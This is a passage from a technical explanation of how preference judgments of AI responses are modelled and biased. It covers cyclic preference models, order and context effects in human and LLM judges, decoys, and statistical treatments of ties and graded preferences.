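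If cycles arise because judges weigh several qualities, an evaluator can ask about each quality separately. The reader who trades errors against prose would rank A, B and C consistently on accuracy, and in the reverse order on writing. The evaluator then combines the two scales with explicit weights, which always gives a single order. Groups that disagree only about how much accuracy, brevity and warmth matter would agree on each separate question, so this also removes one source of pooled cycles.

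LLM judges asked about one quality can still be swayed by others. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told language models to consider only whether responses followed formatting instructions. When two responses did so equally well, the models still tended to prefer one rewritten to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. A narrow question can also produce more cycles. Gupta and Kumar found cycles in more documents for fluency than for coherence, probably because nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had little basis for preferring one. Separate questions should help most when the responses differ noticeably on each quality.

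They also require the evaluator, rather than the judges, to choose the weights. This is more transparent than leaving the weighing to each reader, but the final order may match nobody's overall preference.

### Preference models that allow cycles

The remaining option is to keep the cycles and stop giving each response a single score. A network can take two responses as input and predict which one people will prefer, and its predictions don't have to fit a ranking. Comparing every pair of K candidates this way takes a number of runs that grows with K². Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs.

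The General Preference Model avoids this cost by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow in a plane with coordinates (x, y), and the log-odds that people prefer response 1 to response 2 are

x1y2 − y1x2

The preference score changes sign when the two responses swap places, as it should. If three arrows of length 1, one for each response, point 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next 70% of the time, which is a perfect cycle. The network processes each response only once.

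Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identified a weakness in this design. In a plane, an arrow beats only those that lie less than half a turn ahead of it. Three arrows 120 degrees apart can't all fit within half a turn, so the model can't represent a fourth response that beats all three. More dimensions solve the problem for this cycle, but Huang and colleagues proved that any fixed number of dimensions fails for some cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so a response can beat every member of a cycle by having a high enough score.

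On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the hybrid improved on both Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model, for example by 1.23% with a small Gemma model as its base. It did particularly well on questions with ties, but these don't involve cycles, so the extra flexibility may have helped for some reason other than modeling cycles. Language models trained with the hybrid also did better on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0, but Huang and colleagues changed the training method at the same time, and LLM judges decide that benchmark's comparisons.

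Without a score, developers can't simply pick the highest-scoring response, and in a cycle every response loses to another one. They need another rule, such as choosing the mixture of responses that no other mixture beats. For a perfect three-way cycle, this means producing each response a third of the time. Someone also has to decide whether that mixture is a sensible compromise between groups of users or an accident of how the judgments were pooled (see "Variation within a judge and disagreement between judges").

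The flexibility is also easy to misuse. With 20 items, an unrestricted cyclic part has 171 free parameters and will absorb any misfit to a single scale, including misfit caused by ambiguous or similar responses. A term for similarity, such as the single λ in the nested logit model, can explain failures of strong transitivity without cycles. Since people violate strong transitivity much more readily than weak transitivity, analysts should try the similarity term first and add a cyclic part only if doing so improves predictions of new choices.

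## Effects of order and of the surrounding items

All the models described so far assume that an item makes the same average impression wherever it appears, which is false even for weights. Fechner reported in 1860 that when people lift two equal weights one after the other, they don't call the first and the second heavier equally often. This became known as the time-order error, and it usually favours the second weight.

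The psychologist Åke Hellström, who reviewed this research in 1985, attributed the error to unequal weighting. In his model, each impression is a mixture of the item itself and a reference level, roughly the average of what the person has recently encountered. The second item usually counts for more than the first. Suppose people register 80% of the first item's distance from the reference level and all of the second's. Two equally good items, each 1 unit above the reference level, then come across as 0.8 and 1, so the second seems better. If both are 1 unit below it, they come across as −0.8 and −1, so the first seems better.

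Preferences can follow the same pattern. In a 1967 study by Soon Koh, listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant musical excerpts but the first of two unpleasant ones. *Presentation-order effects for aesthetic stimulus preference* (Englund and Hellström, 2012) reports the same result for jingles and for colour patterns shown one after the other. When two colour patterns were shown side by side, the order effect no longer depended on how attractive they were. Two AI responses on one screen fall between these two cases, because people see them together but read them one at a time.

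Position also matters when people can look at everything for as long as they like. *Telling more than we can know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out on a table. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. None of the shoppers gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Asking judges of AI responses whether the order affected them would therefore be a poor way to find out.

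### A term for order

To include order in the Bradley-Terry model, we add a constant γ to the difference in scale values:

P(first chosen) = 1/(1 + e^−(s1 − s2 + γ))

Here s1 is the scale value of whichever response comes first. People lean towards the first response when γ is positive and towards the second when it is negative. If two responses are equally good and γ is 0.3, people choose the first 57% of the time.

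The usual precaution is counterbalancing, showing each pair equally often in both orders. Pooling the two orders prevents either response from gaining an advantage from its position, but it doesn't recover how often people would prefer each response without an order effect. The table shows what happens when one response is better by 1 unit.

| γ | Better response wins when shown first | Better response wins when shown second | Average of both orders | Gap inferred from the average |
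|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 67% | 73% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |

With a γ of 1, the better response gains 15 points from coming first and loses 23 from coming second, because the logistic curve flattens towards 100%. Its average over the two orders is therefore 69% instead of 73%. With a γ of 0.3, the drop in the average is negligible, so counterbalancing alone is enough when the order effect is small. A large γ mostly causes trouble when it varies between groups of judges or types of task, because the same gap in quality will then look smaller in some than in others.

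Estimating γ removes the distortion and requires no extra judgments. In the third row, the log-odds of 88% and 50% are 2 and 0. The true gap is their average, 1, and γ is half their difference, also 1. Statisticians have had versions of the Bradley-Terry model with an order term since at least the 1970s, and the same term represents home advantage in sports.

A single γ can still hide differences between judges and between pairs. If half of the judges favour the first response with a γ of 1 and the other half favour the second equally strongly, the estimate for the whole group will be zero, yet the better response will win only 69% of the time in either order. Hellström's pattern, in which judges favour the second response in good pairs and the first in bad pairs, could also produce an estimate near zero. An analyst with enough data can let γ differ between judges and vary with the average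 quality of the pair.

### What is known about people comparing AI outputs

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 75 crowd workers compare answers from different language models, using 750 pairs drawn from 25 questions. They counted how often a worker picked the first answer in both orders of a pair, and how often the second. The more common of these two patterns occurred 20% of the time, whereas random choice would produce each one 25% of the time.

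This measure combines order effects with ordinary inconsistency. A judge with no order effect who prefers the better answer 72% of the time would still pick the first answer in both orders 20% of the time (0.72 × 0.28). It is more informative to subtract the rate of picking the second answer both times from the rate of picking the first both times, since the difference equals the change in an answer's chance of winning when it moves from second place to first. Koo and colleagues give both rates for their LLM judges but only the larger one for people. GPT-4 picked the first answer both times in 17% of pairs and the second both times in 6%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from random choice, but the 11-point difference shows an order effect. The 20% for people is compatible with anything from no order effect to one of 20 points.

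A larger dataset leans slightly towards the second response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five human judgments for each of several thousand pairs of AI responses. The combined judgment favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no preference in the rest. Chance can't explain a difference this large across so many pairs. If order caused all of it, γ would be about −0.13, and the combined judgment would favour the second response in 53% of equally good pairs.

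But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The workers also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 got the higher score in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for Response 1. The workers could see both responses when they gave these scores, though, so order could have influenced the scores too. Randomly assigning the responses to the two positions would have separated the effect of order from that of quality.

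The best-controlled human study tested scores rather than choices. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators evaluate English-to-Japanese translations of news, social media posts and short videos. The translations came from nine AI systems and a human. Each screen showed one to four translations of the same document in shuffled order, and the translators marked the errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The scores hardly differed by position on the screen. The translators could revise earlier scores, and marking errors may have drawn their attention to details they would otherwise have skimmed. Position may have more influence on crowd workers who make a quick choice between two chatbot answers.

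Companies commonly randomise the order of the two responses. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes shuffling them in its human evaluations "to avoid positional bias". If a company also records which response came first, it can estimate γ from its existing data. No study seems to have published such an estimate, with its margin of error, for people comparing AI responses in randomised order.

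### Order effects in LLM judges

Researchers have measured order effects far more thoroughly in LLM judges. The effects are often large and vary greatly between models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, whereas GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, a number consistent with chance.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 sets of choices that language models made after seeing each pair of texts in both orders. The share of pairs decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. At the median, a judge that favours one source in 75% of the pairs it decides by content chooses that source in only 65% of all pairs, because the pairs decided by position split evenly between the sources. The effect can also change between runs. When GPT-3.5 made one set of choices twice on the same day, it picked the first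 text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other, so an order term estimated from one run would have been wrong for the other.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 evaluations from 15 LLM judges and found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two responses. Some of this dependence would appear even if γ were constant. With a γ of 0.3, coming first raises a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to 57% if the two are equally good, but only from 95% to 96% if it is already 3 units better. Researchers therefore have to compare the effect in log-odds rather than percentage points to find out whether order matters less to a judge when the difference is clear.

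Researchers disagree about what order effects mean. *Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets them as a sign of indifference in a model that is forced to choose, and reports that averaging the results from both orders gives better predictions of new choices. However, averaging would also improve predictions if order effects were hiding weak preferences.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tried to separate these two explanations. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés, and between wall colours for a child's room, at four levels of quality. In the colour task, with output randomness set to zero, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at every quality level, which looks like complete indifference between the colours. When they raised the randomness, preferences between colours appeared in eight of the 12 combinations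 of model and quality level.

In their invented example, option a is worth 5, option b is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so after counterbalancing each option wins exactly 50% of the time and the preference for b is hidden. If random noise of up to ±0.4 affects the comparison, b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, an average of 62.5%. A perfectly consistent judge therefore provides no information about the difference in value between two options when the order effect is larger than that difference.

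All three models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Yin and colleagues describe this shift as previously unreported in people. However, the preferences of Koh's listeners also shifted with quality, but in the opposite direction, with listeners preferring the second of two pleasant excerpts. These studies used résumés, colours and music, which are too different to show how people and language models would differ on the same pair of AI responses.

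*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, by Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, compares people and language models more directly, though not on judgments of AI responses. Earlier research suggested that it matters whether people update their beliefs as each piece of evidence arrives or only at the end. Cekinmez and colleagues varied when they asked the question and found that many language models differ from the human pattern, and that newer models have stronger positional biases than their predecessors. An order effect measured in an LLM judge is therefore not a substitute for one measured in people. Nobody seems to have tested whether human judges of AI text show a different order effect in their final choice if they score each response right after reading it.

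### Earlier items in a session

When people judge many items in a session, each judgment can influence the next. The contrast that Thurstone described within a pair can also occur between successive items, so that an excellent item makes the next one look worse. In the opposite effect, assimilation, an excellent item makes the next one look better, because people start from their last judgment and don't adjust far enough.

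*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reports assimilation in crowd workers' ratings of machine translations. The workers rated translations in batches of 100. Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the ratings of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order.

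Some of this difference may have arisen because good translations happened to follow other good ones. A regression that controls for each translation's average score gives a smaller effect. Among reliable workers, a score one standard deviation higher on the previous item raised the next score by 0.03, or about 0.07 between the top and bottom thirds. But the average scores come from workers who saw the same order, so controlling for them also removes part of the real effect. The true effect is probably between the two estimates. The effect also shrank during the batch, with the coefficient falling from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last.

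In two tasks with only two possible answers, Mathur and colleagues found the opposite. Reliable workers were less likely to repeat their previous answer, either because of contrast or because they expected the answers to alternate. One task, deciding which of two events happened first, has the same format as choosing between two responses. A judge who has picked the response on the left several times in a row might be inclined to pick the one on the right next.

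Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, compared scores that the same person gave to the same translated sentence in two versions of a document. In one version, the organisers had deliberately spoiled some of the other sentences. Over 8,924 pairs of scores, sentences that came after a spoiled one averaged 1.9 points lower on a 100-point scale than in the intact version. Sentences that came before any spoiled one scored about the same in both. This looks like assimilation, but an error in one sentence can also make the next one harder to understand, which would justify a lower score.

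Judges also need time to learn what range of quality to expect. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores were closer together for items that came early. The two worst items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher. The same response can therefore get a more moderate score at the start of a session than at the end.

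### Range and frequency

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a theory in 1965 that predicts how a whole set of items affects the rating of each one. According to his range-frequency theory, a rating is a compromise between two tendencies. People judge how far an item lies between the worst and the best in the set, and they also try to use each part of the rating scale about equally often. If S is the quality of an item, its rating on a scale from 0 to 1 is

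rating = w × (S − lowest)/(highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

where rank counts upwards from the worst item, N is the number of items, and w is the weight given to the range. Suppose people rate a response with a quality of 6 in three different sets of five, with w = 0.5. The last column converts the result to a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality of the five responses | Range part | Frequency part | Rating, 0 to 1 | Rating, 1 to 5 |
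|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, **6**, 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 3.7 |
| 0, **6**, 8, 9, 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 2.7 |
| 5, **6**, 8, 9, 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 1.9 |

The first two sets have the same best and worst responses, but the rating drops by one point in the second because better responses are more common there. Replacing the worst response with a decent one lowers the rating by another 0.8. Ratings within a set put the responses in the right order, but comparing ratings across sets can reverse that order. For example, the response with a quality of 8 gets 3.6 in the second set, slightly less than the response with a quality of 6 gets in the first.

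This problem affects choices between two responses less, because the shift cancels out if the set raises or lowers both impressions equally. But the set can still alter choices by changing how people weigh one attribute against another. Itamar Simonson and Tversky found in 1992 that the trade-offs people saw in earlier choices influenced how much of one attribute they would later give up for another. A judge who has just seen several slightly longer answers that were much more accurate might become less tolerant of long answers that are only a little more accurate.

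### Ratings of AI speech and translations

The largest documented effect of this kind for AI outputs comes from synthetic speech. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with an earlier listening test in which people rated 187 systems, including some natural speech, from 1 to 5. They then ran four new tests with the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. They recruited 200 listeners, none of whom took part in more than one new test.

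In the original test, none of the top 11 systems received a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked system's average fell by 1.28 points. We would expect some decline because Cooper and Yamagishi selected systems for their high scores, and a few of those scores would have been lucky. But each original average came from 304 ratings, so luck probably explains only a small part of the drop. Listeners didn't adjust completely, though, since they still gave high ratings more often than low ones.

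Cooper and Yamagishi also point to published ratings of Tacotron 2, a speech system that scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The listeners, sentences and versions of the system differed between these tests, so we can't compare the numbers directly, but better competitors may have caused part of the decline. An AI model's average rating could fall in the same way even if its answers didn't change.

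Zouhar and colleagues provide the closest evidence for AI text. Each system's translation appeared on screens with different sets of other translations, so they could compare its scores when the others were stronger or weaker. Stronger alternatives lowered a translation's score by about half a point out of 100 on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1.4 depending on the number of translations and the measure of strength. This contrast effect is tiny compared with the 19-point difference between the best and worst systems when each screen showed three translations.

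Several features of the study probably kept the effect small. The translators were professionals, worked from written descriptions of what each range of scores meant, and saw all the translations of a document over several screens. The human translation ranked fifth out of ten when they saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four together. When translations were shown one at a time, it scored only about a point below the systems that overtook it, so the change in rank may be due to chance.

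AI developers often train models on rankings of more than two responses. In a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI describes asking people to rank four to nine responses to a prompt and then converting each ranking into pairs. This assumes that people would put two responses in the same order whatever else was in the set. No study seems to have tested this by having people rank the same two AI responses alongside different sets of others.

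### Decoys

Changing the surrounding items can affect choices as well as ratings. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding an option that almost nobody wants can make another option more popular. They asked students to choose between two products, such as cars, restaurants, beers or television sets, described by two attributes. Neither product was better on both. They then added a decoy that was worse than one product, the target, but not clearly worse than the other. On average, the decoy raised the target's share of choices by about nine percentage points.

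Here is how the design would look with AI responses, scored on two attributes.

| Response | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 | 5 |
| Competitor | 6 | 8 |
| Decoy | 9 | 3 |

The decoy is as accurate as the target but worse written. It is still more accurate than the competitor, so only the target is clearly better than the decoy overall. One explanation Huber and his colleagues considered uses Parducci's idea of range. The target scores 3 points below the competitor on style, which is the whole range of style scores when those are the only two items. Adding the decoy extends the range to 3 through 8, so the same gap covers only 60% of it.

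The result contradicts every version of Thurstone's model, including those with unequal dispersions and correlations. If people choose the item with the best momentary impression, then an item that is the best of three must also be the best of any two that include it. Adding an option can therefore make people choose the target less often, but never more often. The examples with recordings and buses are consistent with this principle, but the decoy effect requires the impressions themselves to change with the set.

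Researchers dispute whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that they could reproduce it when numbers described the attributes, but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced the products. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn published 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it occurs only when people notice that the target is better than the decoy and have no strong prior preference between the target and the competitor. Trueblood and colleagues, however, found the effect without numbers, when people judged the size of rectangles. In later experiments with shapes, a decoy could also make the target less popular.

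No study seems to have tested decoys with people judging AI text. Zouhar and colleagues use the term "decoy effect" for the influence of stronger translations, but they didn't construct options that were worse than one translation but not worse than another. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that decoys influenced which job candidates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 selected, and that the strength of the effect depended on the decoy's position. The candidates were described by a few attributes, the format in which decoys affect people most, and the results don't show how decoys would affect people judging long responses.

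The attributes of a written response aren't given as numbers, so people may often fail to notice that one response is better than another on every attribute. This is much easier to notice when the worse response is a near-copy of the better one with an obvious mistake. Such pairs can occur when people rank several responses sampled from the same AI model, and the flawed copy could then lead people to rank the original higher against the other responses.

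An experimenter could test this with two responses that people choose about equally often. Half of the judges would see both responses plus a flawed copy of the first, and the rest would see both plus a flawed copy of the second. If each copy raised its original's share by nine points, each response's share would differ by 18 points between the groups, and about 120 judges per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

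### Reducing the effects

Evaluators should randomise which response comes first, record the order and include the order term γ in the analysis. For a reward model, this means adding γ to the difference in scores during training and dropping it when scoring new responses. The correction works only if the order is random, because if stronger models wrote more of the second responses, γ would include part of the real difference in quality.

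For closely matched responses, the standard error of γ is about 2/√n, where n is the number of judgments. With 400 judgments the standard error is 0.1, which is small enough to detect a γ of 0.3 for a group of judges. With 50 judgments from a single judge it is 0.28, so the analyst would have to assume that most judges are similar and let individual estimates differ only moderately from the group's.

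Counterbalancing within a pair doesn't remove the influence of earlier items in the session. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a different random sequence, so that averaging over workers cancels the influence of the previous item. This works only if each item is judged several times. If only one person judges a response, as often happens in training data, randomisation turns a systematic error into a random one but doesn't make that judgment more accurate. Sequence effects were larger at the start of a batch, so it also makes sense to begin with a few practice items and discard the answers.

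Fixed anchor items, which appear in every session, help evaluators notice when the context has changed. If the anchors' ratings go down, newer competitors have probably lowered the other ratings too. But anchors don't prevent context from affecting ratings. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which scores on a listening test with anchors still depended on whether most of the other samples were good or bad.

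The table for Parducci's theory shows how this can happen. If the anchors were the responses with qualities of 0 and 10, they would get ratings of 1 and 5 in both of the first two sets, so they would not reveal that the response between them had lost a full point. At least one anchor should therefore lie in the part of the range where the evaluator wants to compare items.

The remaining precaution is to choose the set of responses deliberately. Knowles and Lo suggest that all judges start with the same calibration set, which should cover the range of quality they will see later and include both human work and weak AI outputs. They leave open whether judges would keep adjusting if the quality later changes.

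A wide range of quality leaves less of the rating scale for small differences. Among the top 11 speech systems, Cooper and Yamagishi found two statistically significant pairwise differences in the original test and 25 when listeners heard only those 11. A developer choosing between the best candidates should show mostly good responses and treat the ratings as valid only within that set. To track progress over several years, a developer should use responses that vary widely in quality and keep the mix the same, or have people compare old and new responses directly.

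When people rank several responses at once, each response should appear alongside different, randomly chosen ones. Zouhar and colleagues relied on this to keep strong responses from systematically disadvantaging particular systems. Randomization balances the effects across systems but doesn't correct the ranking of any particular set, so evaluators should record the complete set, not only the pairs derived from it. They can then check whether people's preference between two responses changes with the others on the screen. They should also leave out flawed near-copies of responses unless they want to study them.

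## Answer formats from forced choice to ratings

Thurstone's judges had to name a winner in every pair. Evaluations of AI responses often allow other answers, such as a tie, "slightly better", or a numerical rating of each response on its own. Each format requires a different assumption about how people turn impressions into answers.

| Format | What the person does | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
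| Forced choice | Picks A or B | The pick follows the better impression, however small the difference |
| Choice with ties | Picks A, B or "equal" | People answer "equal" when the difference is below a fixed threshold |
| Graded preference | Picks "much better", "slightly better" and so on | There is a fixed threshold for each step |
| Category rating | Gives each response a number, for example from 1 to 7 | The boundaries between numbers stay in place across responses and people |
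| Magnitude estimation | Gives a response twice the number if it seems twice as good | Ratios of numbers equal ratios of quality |

(People can also pick the best and worst of several responses; see "Which pairs to show and how often".) The first four formats fit Thurstone's framework. Even a category rating is a kind of comparison, since someone who gives a 5 instead of a 4 places the response above a remembered boundary. Magnitude estimation requires more of raters, and psychologists argued for decades about whether people can do it.

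### Do the numbers measure anything?

S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, thought people could report the strength of a sensation directly. From the 1950s he asked listeners to assign numbers to tones in proportion to their loudness. The averages followed a power law:

number = k × (physical intensity)^n

For loudness, the exponent n is about 0.6 when the physical measure is sound pressure, so a tone seems twice as loud when its pressure is about 3.2 times as high. For electric shock, n is about 3.5. Stevens believed he had found ratio scales of sensation, with a true zero that Thurstone's scales lack.

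A 1954 experiment by Wendell Garner cast doubt on this. Listeners judged which tones were half as loud as a 90-decibel standard. One group heard comparison tones of 55 to 65 decibels, another 65 to 75, and a third 75 to 85. Each group placed "half as loud" near the middle of the range it heard. E. C. Poulton later argued that Stevens's exponents largely reflect such ranges, the choice of standard, and people's habits with numbers. For example, many people count in ones up to ten and in tens after that.

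Stevens replied with experiments that used no numbers. People squeezed a handgrip to match the loudness of a tone, and the results agreed with the exponents he had found separately for loudness and for grip. This makes it unlikely that people's habits with numbers explain everything. But people may have matched the loudest tone to the hardest squeeze and the softest to the lightest, which would produce the same agreement.

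Category ratings don't settle the dispute, because they don't match magnitude estimates. When Stevens plotted the two against each other for loudness, he got a curve instead of a straight line, so equal steps on one scale are unequal on the other.

AI responses don't even have a physical intensity to plot the numbers against. If someone gives one answer a 10 and another a 20, the ranking is probably trustworthy, but there is no reason to believe the second answer is twice as good.

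Annotators can also answer in money, a more familiar unit. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five people put a willingness-to-pay value on more than 25,000 pairs of AI responses. They reported that this took only 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Training on these values gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on choices with Bradley-Terry, so the amounts contained information missing from the choices. The result may depend on how these five people think about money.

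### Two formulas for ties

Psychologists had a practical reason to avoid ties. Samuel Fernberger showed in 1914 that the number of "equal" answers depends on the observer's attitude, which instructions can change. In a forced choice, someone who sees no difference has to guess, and these guesses should split evenly unless an order effect or an irrelevant feature decides them.

Statisticians later extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties. Write π for e^s, where s is an item's scale value, so that item i beats item j with probability πi/(πi + πj). In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that people answer "equal" whenever the difference between their two impressions is smaller than a threshold η. With ν = e^η, this gives

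P(i wins) = πi/(πi + νπj)

P(j wins) = πj/(νπi + πj)

P(tie) = πiπj(ν² − 1)/[(πi + νπj)(νπi + πj)]

If the strengths πi and πj are 2 and 1, and ν is 1.5, then i wins 2/3.5 = 57% of the time, loses 1/4 = 25% of the time, and ties 18% of the time. If ν were 1, there would be no ties and i would win 67% of the time, as under Bradley-Terry.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 keeps the odds of winning against losing at πi/πj and adds ties in proportion to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

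P(i wins) = πi/(πi + πj + ν√(πiπj))

P(tie) = ν√(πiπj)/(πi + πj + ν√(πiπj))

Here ν has a different meaning. With strengths of 2 and 1, a value of 1.5 would produce 41% ties. To get 18% ties, ν has to be 0.46, and i then wins 55% of the time and loses 27%.

Both formulas make ties most common between equal items, but they imply different treatments of a tie. An analyst using plain Bradley-Terry can discard ties or count each as half a win for both items. The table shows the gap each method would give in the example, where the true gap is ln 2, or 0.69.

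| Treatment of ties | If Rao and Kupper are right | If Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Count half a win each | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Under Davidson's model, discarding ties gives exactly the right gap between two items, while counting each tie as half a win for each item makes the gap too small. Under Rao and Kupper's model, counting half-wins is nearly right, and discarding ties makes the gap too large.

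*Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) recounts that the statistician Herbert David objected to Davidson's assumption because, under it, draws don't affect the estimated gap within a pair. If A beats B 20 times and loses 10 times, Davidson's model gives a gap of 0.69 with or without 970 draws as well. Most people would think 970 draws make A and B nearly equal, and Rao and Kupper's model does cut the gap to 0.35.

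### Ties on Chatbot Arena

Ties made up 20.4% of the Chatbot Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed. Both formulas, with a single ν for all pairs of AI models, missed the observed ties by more than 10%. Ameli and colleagues then let the threshold vary by pair, adding a contribution from each of the two AI models to avoid a separate parameter for every pair. This reduced the error in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude.

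The improvement looks much smaller for individual votes. With one tie parameter, Rao and Kupper's model gave voters' responses a geometric mean probability of 36.4%. The version with the most flexible ties raised this to 36.6%, using 2,709 parameters instead of 130. Some pairs of AI models tie more often than others, but knowing which ones barely helps predict the next vote. The two formulas also fit almost equally well, with Rao and Kupper's slightly ahead.

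Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether draws provide any information about the AI models. They used three sets of human votes from the Arena platform, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. They processed the votes in order, predicting each one from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved prediction accuracy by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though they still had to predict the draws. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference. Davidson's model would explain this result, since counting a draw as half a win pulls the ratings too close together.

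Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often draws occurred, except that draws were 4–11% less likely when the gap was among the largest.

They concluded that draws mostly reflect the query. The evidence about queries supports this, but Davidson's formula already predicts that ratings have a weak effect. If 35% of votes between equal models are draws, the formula gives 31.5% for models 200 Elo points apart, a drop of only a tenth. The results also don't show that draws are meaningless for individual responses. Two models of very different strength may both answer "What is the capital of France?" perfectly, in which case a draw is the correct verdict.

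People's use of ties varies widely between studies. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people called a tie in 22% of their judgments of dialogue pairs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people marked 39 of 96 pairs (41%) as equally good. LLM judges tend to call far fewer ties. On the dialogue pairs from the first study, Gemma 4 called a tie in 0.6% of its judgments and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. Agreement between people and LLM judges therefore depends heavily on whether the calculation includes ties.

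### How much better?

A graded preference adds more thresholds to Rao and Kupper's model. Suppose people answer "about the same" when the difference in impressions is below 0.5, "slightly better" when it is between 0.5 and 2, and "much better" above that. If A's scale value is 1 higher than B's and the noise is logistic, the expected answers are 27% "A much better", 35% "A slightly better", 20% "about the same", 14% "B slightly better" and 5% "B much better".

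The extra detail adds little information when two responses are close and a lot when they are far apart. The table shows how many forced choices give as much information about the gap as a single detailed answer, assuming the analyst knows the thresholds.

| True gap | Forced choices for the better response | Value of one answer with ties allowed | Value of one five-level answer |
|---|---|---|---|
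| 0 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.6 | 4.4 |

At a gap of 3, nearly everyone picks the better response, so another forced choice adds almost no information about the size of the gap. The proportion of "much" to "slightly" answers still changes with the gap.

Developers have used graded answers to train reward models, mostly with values chosen by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three methods:

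- For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in scores, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so that the network had to separate strongly preferred responses further.
- For HelpSteer2, Nvidia multiplied the training loss by up to 3 for strong preferences, which treats a strong preference like a weak one that occurred several times.
- A third method replaces each answer with a probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. Under Bradley-Terry, these correspond to gaps of 2.9 and 0.6.

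Afsharrad and colleagues instead learned the thresholds and the scores together from the human answers in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Across six combinations of three base models and two datasets, the version with symmetric thresholds had the best RewardBench average in three, and one of the hand-chosen methods had the best in the other three. So the gain in picking the better response is uncertain. Learned thresholds were clearly better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 new human judgments, they predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Among finished reward models with thresholds fitted afterward, the best came within one level only 49% of the time.

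The thresholds are the same for everybody, although one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". "Much better" does seem more dependable than "slightly better". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people were more likely to prefer the same response again if they had called it "much better" (see "Variation within a judge and disagreement between judges").

Agreement between judges can also measure how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments per pair. A reward model that learned from how strongly the four judgments agreed scored 3 percentage points higher on RewardBench than plain Bradley-Terry. Response time was not a useful signal, though one might expect it to be longer for close pairs. Agreement is close to the share of choices, which Thurstone originally used to measure distance, but it requires several judges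 for every pair.

### When choosing and rating disagree

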